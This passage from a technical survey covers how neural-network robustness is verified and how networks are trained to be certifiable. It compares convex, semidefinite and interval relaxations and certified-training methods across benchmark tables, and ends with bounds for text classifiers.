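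A collective certificate is a proof about all the decisions together. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt et al., 2021) introduced the idea for networks that label the nodes of a graph. Each label depends only on nearby nodes, so a change in one part of the graph cannot affect labels far away. On Citeseer, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable changes to the nodes' features from 7 to 351.

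The street-scene certificates of Massena and colleagues work on the same principle. In the earlier example, at most 100 of about a million pixels can flip. A separate certificate for each pixel would prove nothing there, because the attack budget is larger than any single pixel's certified radius.

### The one-neuron barrier

By 2019 several fast verifiers relaxed one ReLU at a time, and it seemed possible that a more careful version would certify much more. Salman and colleagues used their 22 years of processor time to test this with the full linear program, which gives the best bound any such method can reach. They also proved that a verifier can't improve on this bound by forming the dual of the original problem without relaxing the ReLUs first, because the best bound it can get that way is the same.

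The table shows some of their results on MNIST, as percentages of the test images, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The budgets limit the change per pixel. The exact solver was limited to one hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the table gives the range in which the true robust accuracy lies.

| Training | Budget | Not broken by PGD | Exact solver | Full linear program | Fast bound |
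|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.6 | 51.3 to 79.6 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| On PGD examples | 0.03 | 95.8 | 94.2 to 95.8 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 84.1 | 65.6 to 83.8 | 38.4 | 28.7 |
| With the fast bound | 0.1 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| With the fast bound | 0.3 | 42.7 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 33.2 |

In the third row, the linear program certifies about 10 points more decisions than the fast bound, but still 46 points fewer than survive the attack. At least 27 of those 46 points are due to the looseness of the linear program's bound, since the exact solver proved that 65.6% of the decisions are correct and stable. Salman and colleagues tested seven MNIST cases in which the network had not been trained to suit the bound. The linear program closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between the fast bound and the attack.

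Salman and colleagues also compared budgets on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the smallest budget at which a PGD attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest budget that the linear program could certify. For all the CIFAR-10 networks, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier and concluded that better one-neuron relaxations of this type would not remove it.

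### Two ways past the barrier

The barrier applies to relaxations that describe a ReLU only by its input $z$ and its output $h$. But $z$ is a sum over the previous layer, and the triangle relaxation does not account for how much each term contributes to it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derived the tightest relaxation that includes those terms.

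Their relaxation is exact on the example. Since $x_1$ is at most 1 and $1 + x_2$ is never negative, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ is at most $1 + x_2$. In the same way, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is at most $1 - x_2$. Adding the two gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; (1 + x_2) + (1 - x_2) = 2.$$

Each inequality concerns a single neuron, but the two can be combined because both are written in terms of the network's inputs. The triangle's upper line for $h_1$ is the average of two valid upper bounds, $1 + x_1$ and $1 + x_2$, so it is looser than the smaller one wherever they differ.

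A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of these inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found an algorithm that identifies the one a candidate solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. A verifier can therefore start with the triangles and add inequalities only where they help. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also proved that the gap between the triangle relaxation and the new, tighter one can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

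Joint-neuron relaxations instead constrain several neurons of a layer together. On the square, $|z_1| + |z_2|$ never exceeds 2, because it equals twice the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$. And $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the average of $z$ and $|z|$, so

$$h_1 + h_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + \frac{|z_1| + |z_2|}{2} \;\le\; x_1 + 1 \;\le\; 2.$$

This is also exact. The number of possible groups grows quickly with layer size, so practical verifiers such as kPoly use small groups.

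Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared these methods on seven networks. The table covers four of those networks and shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified. The last column shows how many images the network still classified correctly under a gradient attack.

| Network | Backward substitution | Triangle linear program | Tightened one-neuron program | Joint-neuron (kPoly) | Not broken |
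|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×100 neurons | 160 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9×200 neurons | 259 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for certification | 652 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, PGD training | 359 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

On the first two networks, the tightened program improves greatly on the triangle program but still certifies little more than half of the images that the attack could not break. It is also slow, taking almost an hour per image on the nine-layer network, although the triangle program already took 47 minutes. A faster version, which adds one new inequality per neuron to backward substitution, took 57 seconds and certified 392 images on that network. It beat the full triangle program on six of the seven networks.

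### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan and colleagues proposed another method in 2018, a semidefinite relaxation for networks of any depth. It in effect replaces every number in the network with a vector. The number 1 becomes a fixed unit vector $e$, a product of two numbers becomes a dot product, and the value of a neuron is its vector's dot product with $e$. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$ always satisfies $h(h - z) = 0$, since the output is either zero or equal to the input. The relaxation imposes this condition on the corresponding dot products. Ordinary numbers are the special case in which all the vectors lie along $e$, so the relaxed maximum can't be smaller than the true one.

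For the example we can solve it by hand. The condition $h \cdot (h - z) = 0$ puts the vector $h$ on a sphere that has $z$ as a diameter. The value of $h$ is then at most half the sum of the value of $z$ and the length of $z$. For the two neurons together,

$$e \cdot (h_1 + h_2) \;\le\; e \cdot x_1 + \frac{\|z_1\| + \|z_2\|}{2}.$$

The vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ have length at most 1, so $\|z_1\|^2 + \|z_2\|^2 = 2\|x_1\|^2 + 2\|x_2\|^2 \le 4$, and the lengths of $z_1$ and $z_2$ add up to at most $2\sqrt{2}$. The bound is $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41, which is below the margin of 2.5. The semidefinite relaxation therefore certifies the decision, which the full linear program failed to do.

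The method requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons. Chiu and colleagues estimate that its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and that its practical limit is about 10,000 neurons.

#### Using the idea inside bound propagation

SDP-CROWN uses the semidefinite argument only to improve the constant term in CROWN's linear formulas, and it adds one parameter per layer. In the earlier example with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, CROWN's bound was $x_1 + \sqrt{2}$. That bound allows $|z_1|$ and $|z_2|$ to reach $\sqrt{2}$ at the same time. But on the disc $z_1^2 + z_2^2$ is at most 2, so $|z_1| + |z_2|$ is at most 2 and the formula becomes $x_1 + 1$. Its maximum is 2, which equals the achievable movement. Chiu and colleagues proved that for $n$ ReLUs whose inputs fill a ball centred at zero, the new constant is the best possible for the given slopes and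 up to $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than the old one.

SDP-CROWN was tested on networks retrained to have small Lipschitz constants. Many other networks stretch inputs much more in some directions than in others, which turns a ball of inputs into a long, tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this shape in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, it encloses an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, tilted at 45 degrees to the axes, in a circle that is ten times too wide in the ellipse's narrow direction.

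Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call this geometric loss and distinguish it from functional loss, which arises when the linear formula fits the enclosing shape poorly. Their new version keeps the tilted shape for the first layer of such networks and adjusts the formulas' slopes, which SDP-CROWN took from alpha-CROWN. The table gives their results, in percent, for three of 14 networks under $\ell_2$ budgets. Splitting means branch and bound with a limit of 150 seconds per image.

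| Network | Budget | alpha-CROWN | beta-CROWN (with splitting) | SDP-CROWN | New version | New version with splitting | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Lipschitz constant | 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |

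On the MNIST network, only 2% of the images remain undecided, so loose bounds can affect the result for very few of them. The barrier that Salman and colleagues measured was therefore specific to one family of relaxations, at least for networks of this size. In the third row, more images remain undecided (14.5%). On the first network, even the plain product of layer constants certifies 47.5% of the images, far more than alpha-CROWN, but it certifies none on the other two.

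#### Doubly non-negative relaxations

The semidefinite relaxation still allows combinations that no real input produces. In its worst-case solution for the example, the vectors for $h_1 - z_1$ and $1 + x_2$ have a dot product of about $-0.29$. For a real input, both quantities are non-negative numbers, so their product can't be negative. A doubly non-negative relaxation requires all such products to be at least zero, which rules out this solution. No other solution reaches its movement of 2.41, so the new bound is lower.

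In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) plotted the same pair of neurons and found a visibly smaller region of allowed outputs. They then solved the relaxation for small networks with random weights, where a mixed-integer solver could compute the exact answer. On 100 networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, their bound matched the exact one in 95% of cases. In tests on wider and deeper networks, the relaxation itself was exact in all but two cases. It is unknown whether the relaxation stays that tight for large, trained networks.

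The main difficulty is solving the relaxation. The direct method ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 neurons per layer. Zhang and colleagues instead restricted the vectors to two dimensions, which leaves far fewer unknowns, but the search can then stop at a local optimum. The bound is valid only at the global optimum, so such a search may report a movement that is too small. They added a test to confirm whether a solution is the global optimum. Depending on the network's shape, 84% to 100% of the solutions were. The test never approved a wrong solution, but it currently requires solving a problem as large as the one they were trying to avoid.

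Published figures suggest such a check is worthwhile. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues reported that BM-Full, an older semidefinite verifier that also restricts the vectors' dimension, certified 53% of 200 images for a small MNIST network. In 2026 Chiu and colleagues reported that only 50.5% survived a PGD attack, for what appears to be the same network, images and perturbation budget. If they are the same, at least five of the certified decisions have counterexamples. Neither paper discusses the discrepancy.

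### How the error grows with depth and budget

Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Relaxation*, studied the error of the triangle relaxation by pushing it to an extreme. They replaced every ReLU with the upper line of its triangle, which turns the whole network into a single linear function, and compared its outputs with the real ones at the same input. The relaxation allows these outputs, so their distance from the real ones is a lower bound on its worst error. (The paper uses "sound" and "complete" in the opposite sense from most of this literature.)

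An error made in one layer is multiplied by the weights and line slopes of every later layer. If each layer doubles the error it receives, an error from the first of ten layers reaches the output 512 times as large. Papamichail and colleagues conclude that the error grows exponentially with depth when every weight, multiplied by the slope of its line, has an absolute value of at least 1. That condition doesn't quite guarantee exponential growth, because positive and negative weights can cancel. It is also stricter than necessary in practice. The researchers generated 30 random networks with weights between $-1$ and 1, which hardly ever meet the condition, and the lower and upper bounds on the error both still grew exponentially with depth.

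The growth was roughly linear in the budget on two small networks, one for MNIST and one for pictures of clothing, with per-pixel budgets from 0 to 1. CROWN's slack in the example also grows linearly, since it equals the budget. The effect on decisions was more abrupt. The linear version gave the same classes as the real network on small regions, but the two quickly began to differ beyond a threshold that depended on the class. By a budget of 0.5, they gave different classes for nearly every input.

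None of this measures the slack of a certificate directly. A verifier bounds the margin, a combination of outputs in which errors in the individual logits may partly cancel. It also uses the lower side of each triangle where that tightens the bound.

Many different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may bound some of them more tightly than others. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader et al., 2024) examines which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation can bound exactly. For functions of a single input, tighter relaxations can do this for a larger class than intervals can. Some fairly simple functions of several inputs, which are convex and never decreasing in any input, have no ReLU network that the triangle relaxation can bound exactly. Training can therefore reduce slack but can't always remove it when the verifier relaxes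 neurons this way.

### What a measured gap shows

For a real network we usually know only the verifier's bound $U$ and the largest movement an attack found, $L$. The distance between them has two parts:

$$U - L \;=\; \underbrace{(U - D^*)}_{\text{slack}} \;+\; \underbrace{(D^* - L)}_{\text{shortfall of the attack}}.$$

Determining the size of each part requires the exact value $D^*$. Salman and colleagues ran an exact solver that finished on every image for the networks trained with the fast bound, so the corresponding parts of the accuracy gap can be separated for those networks. At a budget of 0.1, the accuracy certified by the linear program was 3.9 percentage points lower than the accuracy under the PGD attack. Slack in the linear program accounts for 2.8 of those points, and counterexamples that PGD missed account for 1.1. At a budget of 0.3, the gap was 2.9 points, of which only 0.3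 were slack. Most of the gap at 0.3 therefore came from the attack, though someone who saw only the attack and linear program results would probably have attributed it to the relaxation.

A gap in accuracy counts the stable inputs whose slack is at least as large as the margin left over in the worst case, so it doesn't measure how large the slack is. For example, a method with a slack of 1 on every image certifies all the stable decisions if each has a worst-case margin above 1, and none if every margin is below 1. This is one reason a verifier can look good on one network and useless on another.

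The comparison also requires that the attack and the certificate use the same model, inputs and budget, and that both shares have the same denominator. If an attack may change every pixel by 0.1 and a certificate covers an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.1, the different budgets may cause most of the difference between their results. Dividing one count by all test images and the other by only the correctly classified ones creates a gap even if both methods are perfect.

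#### Proving that a decision can be broken

For smooth networks, a bound on curvature can narrow the range from both sides. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use it to prove both that small changes are safe and that somewhat larger ones can break the decision. Let $\ell$ be the chosen class's lead over a rival, $G$ the length of the lead's gradient at the original input, and $K$ a limit on how much that gradient can change per unit of distance. As with the curvature bound for pixel changes, a change of length $r$ lowers the lead by at most $Gr + Kr^2/2$. A change of the same length made directly against the gradient lowers it by at least $Gr - Kr^2/2$. Setting each expression equal to $\ell$ gives two radii:

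$$r_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\sqrt{G^2 + 2K\ell} - G}{K}, \qquad r_{\text{broken}} = \frac{G - \sqrt{G^2 - 2K\ell}}{K}.$$

No change shorter than $r_{\text{safe}}$ can make this rival win, and a change of length $r_{\text{broken}}$ against the gradient removes the lead. With several rivals, each radius is the smallest value over all rivals. For $\ell = 1$, $G = 4$ and $K = 2$, the radii are 0.236 and 0.268, and the true limit lies between them. Entesari and colleagues use the term attack certificate for the guarantee that a change of length $r_{\text{broken}}$ removes the lead. They define the certification gap as the share of correctly classified inputs for which the budget falls between the two radii.

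An attack certificate exists only if $G^2 \ge 2K\ell$. If $K$ is 10 instead of 2, the condition fails and only a safe radius of 0.2 remains, so a tight value of $K$ matters. Entesari and colleagues tighten it by limiting how far the gradient can differ from its value at the original input, instead of how far it can differ between any two inputs. They illustrate the gain with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function whose steepest slope is 1. The average slope between the point 2 and any other point is below 0.582.

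The method builds up $K$ from the layers. If a network applies $g$ and then $f$, with Lipschitz constants $L_g$ and $L_f$ and curvature limits $K_g$ and $K_f$, then under an $\ell_2$ budget the whole has a curvature of at most

$$K \;\le\; K_g L_f + K_f L_g^2.$$

Computing $K$ this way again multiplies worst cases across layers, and one of the constants is squared. In a deep network not trained to keep these constants small, $K$ may be too large for any attack certificate to exist, even where an ordinary attack succeeds easily.

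## Experiments in training networks that are easier to certify

The slack in a bound depends on the network as well as on the verifier, so researchers can reduce it by training the network differently instead of improving the verifier. This approach, called certified training, minimises a loss computed from the bound.

### How the weights change the slack

In the two-neuron example, give $x_2$ an adjustable weight $w$ between 0 and 1, so that

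$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + w x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - w x_2).$$

The original network has $w = 1$. On the square where each coordinate changes by at most 1, the largest achievable movement is 2 for every value of $w$. If both neurons are active, the movement is $2x_1$, and if only one is, it is at most $1 + w$. But the bounds depend on $w$. Intervals give $2 + 2w$ and backward substitution gives $2 + w$, so their slacks are $2w$ and $w$. With a starting margin of 2.5, intervals certify the decision if $w$ is below 0.25, and backward substitution certifies it if $w$ is below 0.5.

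Training against attacks would not lower $w$, because the worst inputs have $x_1 = 1$ and both neurons active. For those inputs the movement is $2x_1$, which does not depend on $w$.

### Training on a bound

Adversarial and certified training both train weights to minimise, on average, the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss $J$ that any allowed input change can cause. Nobody can compute this maximum for a large network, so both methods replace it with a quantity that is easier to compute. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, usually PGD. As Brau and colleagues point out, this is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can reduce it while worse inputs remain.

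Certified training uses an upper bound. The usual cross-entropy loss falls as the correct class's lead over each rival grows. If a verifier has proved that the lead over class $j$ is at least $\underline{\ell}_j$ on the whole perturbation set, then

$$J_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \text{ within budget}} J(x') \;\le\; J_{\text{bound}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{\ell}_j}\Big).$$

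In the example with $w = 1$, intervals prove only that the lead is at least $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$, so $J_{\text{bound}}$ is 1.70, while the loss at the worst input is 0.47. Lowering $w$ to 0 reduces $J_{\text{bound}}$ to 0.47 too, so gradient descent on the bound lowers $w$, which training against attacks would not do.

The same idea can help with networks that control machines. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues passed whole sets of altered inputs through a control network during training and penalised large output sets. Verifiers could then prove the network safe for input changes up to nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning. This was true of several verifiers, so the benefit was not specific to one bound.

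### Looser bounds often train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with plain intervals usually gave better results than training with tighter bounds. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five bounds, and certified each trained network with the bound used to train it. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3. They measured each bound's tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation budget.

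| Bound | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy after training (%) | Bound jumps as weights change | Highly sensitive to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 | no | no |
| hBox (linear formulas, but intervals at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7 | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP (CROWN with interval limits for hidden neurons) | 2.15 | 75.4 | yes | yes |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8 | no | yes |
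| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | yes | yes |

Results on three more datasets were similar. CROWN-IBP slightly outperformed intervals in one case, 41.1% to 40.4%, but no tighter bound consistently beat intervals.

Training with hBox gave a lower certified accuracy than training with intervals, even though hBox is never looser. hBox certifies every decision that intervals certify, so the best network for hBox must have at least as high a certified accuracy as the best one for intervals. Gradient descent therefore missed better weights that a perfect optimiser would have found.

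#### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute these failures to two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity. An example is a single neuron with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + v) + 1$, where $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and training adjusts $v$. For any $v$ from $-1$ to 1, the smallest true output is 1. CROWN sets the slope of its lower line by comparing the two ends of the neuron's input range. If $v$ is just below zero, the slope is 0 and the bound is exactly 1. If $v$ is just above zero, the slope is 1 and the bound drops to almost 0. The gradient just below zero does not reflect this drop, so a small training step can make the loss much worse.

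The second property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction. In CROWN and Fast-Lin, the upper line for a ReLU has slope $u/(u - l)$, a ratio of two quantities that depend on the weights, and each further layer nests more of these ratios. For a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the bound can have a degree of up to 60,000. Functions of this kind tend to have many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

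Jovanović and colleagues tested how discontinuities in the bounds affect training. They first widened the interval before each ReLU by 2 at each end, and certified accuracy fell to 73.4%. They then let the extra width vary between 0 and 2 in a sawtooth pattern, which is never looser than the constant widening but adds jumps. With one jump per unit, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%, so the tighter bound helped. Certified accuracy fell to 24.9% with 300 jumps per unit and to 11.3% with 1,000, about the accuracy of a network that answers "1" for every digit.

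This is good evidence that jumps can ruin training, although the artificial jumps may be much more frequent than those in CROWN. It is harder to say how much each property contributes in the ordinary bounds. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the bounds one property at a time. Removing jumps often made a bound looser or introduced new jumps elsewhere, and none of the modified bounds outperformed intervals.

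#### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, averaging the loss over nearby weights should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replaced the loss at weights $\theta$ with

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \text{average of } J(\theta + \sigma\eta) \text{ over Gaussian noise } \eta.$$

They proved that this average is continuous and differentiable everywhere, provided that the original loss doesn't grow too fast. In the one-neuron example, the sudden drop at $v = 0$ becomes a slope that gradient descent can follow. (Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input of a finished network, whereas this method adds it to the weights during training.)

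The experiments used two methods to estimate the average loss over random shifts of the network's weights. PGPE needs only the loss at the shifted weights, while RGS also uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for one network design.

| Bound | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
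| CROWN | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With smoothing, the order reverses and the tightest bound gives the best network. This supports the explanation that tight bounds fail because of the optimisation. However, the gain over ordinary interval training is only 0.65 percentage points, and the method needs a suitable noise level. On one network, a $\sigma$ of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ worked, but $10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ flattened the loss almost completely.

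### What interval training does to the weights

Poor optimisation explains why training with tight bounds does badly. It doesn't explain why much looser interval bounds do well, but *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2024) showed that training with them changes the weights until the intervals are no longer loose.

Their theory covers networks without ReLUs. If two layers have weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and each input can change by $\epsilon$, the true ranges of the outputs have radii

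$$|W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1}, \qquad \text{while intervals give} \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The first formula lets positive and negative terms cancel before taking absolute values. Mao and colleagues define the tightness of the intervals as the true radius divided by the interval radius, so a value of 1 means that the intervals are exact. Without its ReLUs, the example network has a tightness of $2/(2 + 2w)$, which rises from 0.5 to 1 as $w$ falls from 1 to 0.

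Interval bounds are exact only if no effects cancel, which means that all the paths from a given input to a given output must move that output in the same direction. This severely restricts the network. In a two-layer network with ten inputs and ten outputs, where every input affects every output, only 19 of the 100 directions of influence can be chosen freely, and those 19 determine the other 81.

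Random weights are far from meeting this condition. With 500 hidden neurons, the expected tightness is about 0.056, because a sum of terms with random signs grows much more slowly than the sum of their sizes. The expected tightness also falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the interval loss pushes the weights towards higher tightness than the ordinary loss does.

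Their experiments on ReLU networks were consistent with this. Interval training brought tightness close to 1, whereas adversarial training hardly raised it. The adversarially trained networks were more accurate on unaltered images but less robust. The restriction on signs also explains why certified accuracy improved when they made networks wider but not deeper. A wider network has more available paths, while a deeper one has more signs that must agree.

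### Mixing attacks with bounds

Since near-exact intervals restrict a network so much, newer methods use the interval loss in a weaker form.

SABR first runs an attack to find a bad input, then propagates intervals from a small box containing it instead of from the whole perturbation set. In the original example with $w = 1$, the attack finds $(1, 0)$. A box of radius 0.1 with this point on its edge covers $x_1$ from 0.8 to 1 and $x_2$ from $-0.1$ to 0.1. Intervals bound the movement in this box by 2.2, compared with 4 for the whole square, so the loss has a much weaker effect on $w$.

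MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average,

$$J = (1 - \alpha)\,J_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,J_{\text{bound}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is adversarial training, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is interval training. The size of the box has a similar role in SABR.

Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack can miss bad inputs and the small box leaves out most of the perturbation set. This doesn't affect the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the trained network over the full perturbation set, and it can use much tighter bounds than intervals.

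### Results with equal tuning

Papers on certified training often compared a carefully tuned new method with older published figures. For a fairer comparison, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer network with each method, tuned every method systematically and used the same verifier throughout. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training.

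| Training | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Not broken, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Not broken, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | about 0 | 72.42 | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 |
| Intervals | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
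| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

The "about 0" entries are based on only the first ten images. The verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds each, but this would happen about one time in 20 even if it could certify 26% of all images within that limit.

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, MTL-IBP, which mixes attacks with bounds during training, beats interval training by more than eight points in certified accuracy and eleven in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, it gains almost six points in ordinary accuracy but only 0.13 in certified accuracy. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the lead of the best newer methods over interval training fell from 0.52 to 0.15 points when the methods were tuned equally.

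After interval training at 8/255, only 0.2% of the images are correctly classified and survive the attack but lack a certificate, so training has removed nearly all the slack that affects these decisions. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, interval training also left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, so an exact verifier has far fewer cases to split. But at 8/255 the interval-trained network classifies fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 79% for EDAC.

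*CTBENCH* also measured how tight the intervals were after training. At small budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest intervals, because less restrictive training produced better networks and the verifier could still certify them despite the looser intervals. At large budgets there was no clear relationship. The methods also tended to fail on the same images. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, none of six methods could certify 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the methods had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images, which suggests that some images are hard for all of them.

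Reporting a single pair of accuracies per method can mislead, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026) ran 300 training trials per method on each task and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures. At 2/255, the best settings all came from SABR and MTL-IBP. At 8/255, intervals and CROWN-IBP were best for high ordinary accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP were best for high certified accuracy, but the differences were modest. They conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled.

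Researchers commonly choose a method's settings by its results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison so that their figures would be comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. Many published accuracies, including some of those above, are therefore probably too high.

### Certified and empirical accuracy at 8/255

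Ladner and colleagues list a seven-layer network trained with MTL-IBP among the problems for the 2026 verification competition. On CIFAR-10, its ordinary accuracy is 57.19% and its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.49%. Empirical robust accuracy can be much higher at the same budget. The best of ten RobustBench models that *Auto-ART* selected has 70.69%, and *Auto-ART* calls it the state of the art. Empirically robust networks also do better on unaltered images, with ordinary accuracies of 82% to 94% for the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026).

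The difference of 35.2 points between 70.69% and 35.49% is not a measure of slack, because the figures belong to different networks. Let $R_a$ be the true robust accuracy of the network with the high empirical figure, and $R_c$ that of the certified one. Then

$$70.69 - 35.49 \;=\; \underbrace{(70.69 - R_a)}_{\text{attack failure}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_a - R_c)}_{\text{difference between networks}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_c - 35.49)}_{\text{undecided inputs}}.$$

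The last part is at most 1.34 points, the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time. The first part is unknown, since a stronger attack might succeed on more images. The middle part includes the loss caused by certified training and the effect of any differences in network design, size and training data.

The *CTBENCH* results help to separate these effects because they come from a single network design. EDAC's empirical robust accuracy there was 42.48%, about seven points above the competition network's certified accuracy. The other 28 points of the 35-point difference lie between two networks, neither of which was trained to be certifiable, so most of the difference may have little to do with certification. But it is unclear whether certified training would gain as much from the same improvements.

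#### Generated training images

One of those improvements is extra training data. Wang and colleagues trained the network that reached 70.69% by adding images generated by a diffusion model to adversarial training.

The effect of generated images on certified accuracy is harder to isolate. Hu and colleagues trained a LipNeXt network with generated images, and its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 108/255, was about ten percentage points higher than that of their versions trained without them. That network was also at least twice as large, so the images may not explain the whole gain.

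## Certificates for text and language models

Unlike a pixel value, a word can't change slightly, so budgets for text are defined by the number of changes. Verifiers have to convert this number into a form their methods can bound.

### How many texts a budget allows

A substitution budget lets an attacker replace up to $k$ words, each with an alternative from a fixed list, usually of synonyms. An edit budget allows up to $k$ insertions, deletions and replacements. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other.

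Take a 20-word sentence with five alternatives for each word. There are $\binom{20}{i}$ ways to choose $i$ words to replace and $5^i$ ways to replace them, so the number of allowed sentences, including the original, is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{20}{i}\,5^i.$$

| Largest number of replacements $k$ | Allowed sentences | Time to test all at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 147,351 | 2.5 minutes |
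| 5 | 51.6 million | 14 hours |
| 20 | $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ | 116,000 years |

For $k = 3$, a verifier can run the classifier on every sentence. If the decision never changes, this gives a certificate with no slack. But if the attacker may use any of 50,000 words, three replacements give more than $10^{17}$ sentences. The number of variants also grows quickly with character edits. A text of 100 characters, with 27 possible symbols, has about 5,300 variants at one edit and roughly 14 million at two.

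### Boxes around word embeddings

Language models turn each word into a vector, its embedding. In 2019, Jia and colleagues and, separately, Huang and colleagues used embeddings to apply interval bound propagation to text. In the basic version, the verifier finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the embeddings of a word and its allowed alternatives. These ranges form a box that contains all the allowed vectors for that word. The verifier then propagates the boxes through the network using interval arithmetic. A single pass can certify the decision for all $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ sentences counted in the last row of the table.

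Some of the slack comes from corners of the box that match no word. Suppose a word has the embedding $(0, 0)$, its two alternatives have $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the margin falls by $x_1 + x_2$. Either alternative lowers the margin by 1, but the box also contains $(1, 1)$, where the margin falls by 2. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) starts from the convex hull of each word's synonyms, here the triangle between the three points. The triangle excludes the corner and gives the exact maximum drop of 1. It still contains points between the words, such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, where a nonlinear network may change its decision even if it gives the right answer for every actual word.

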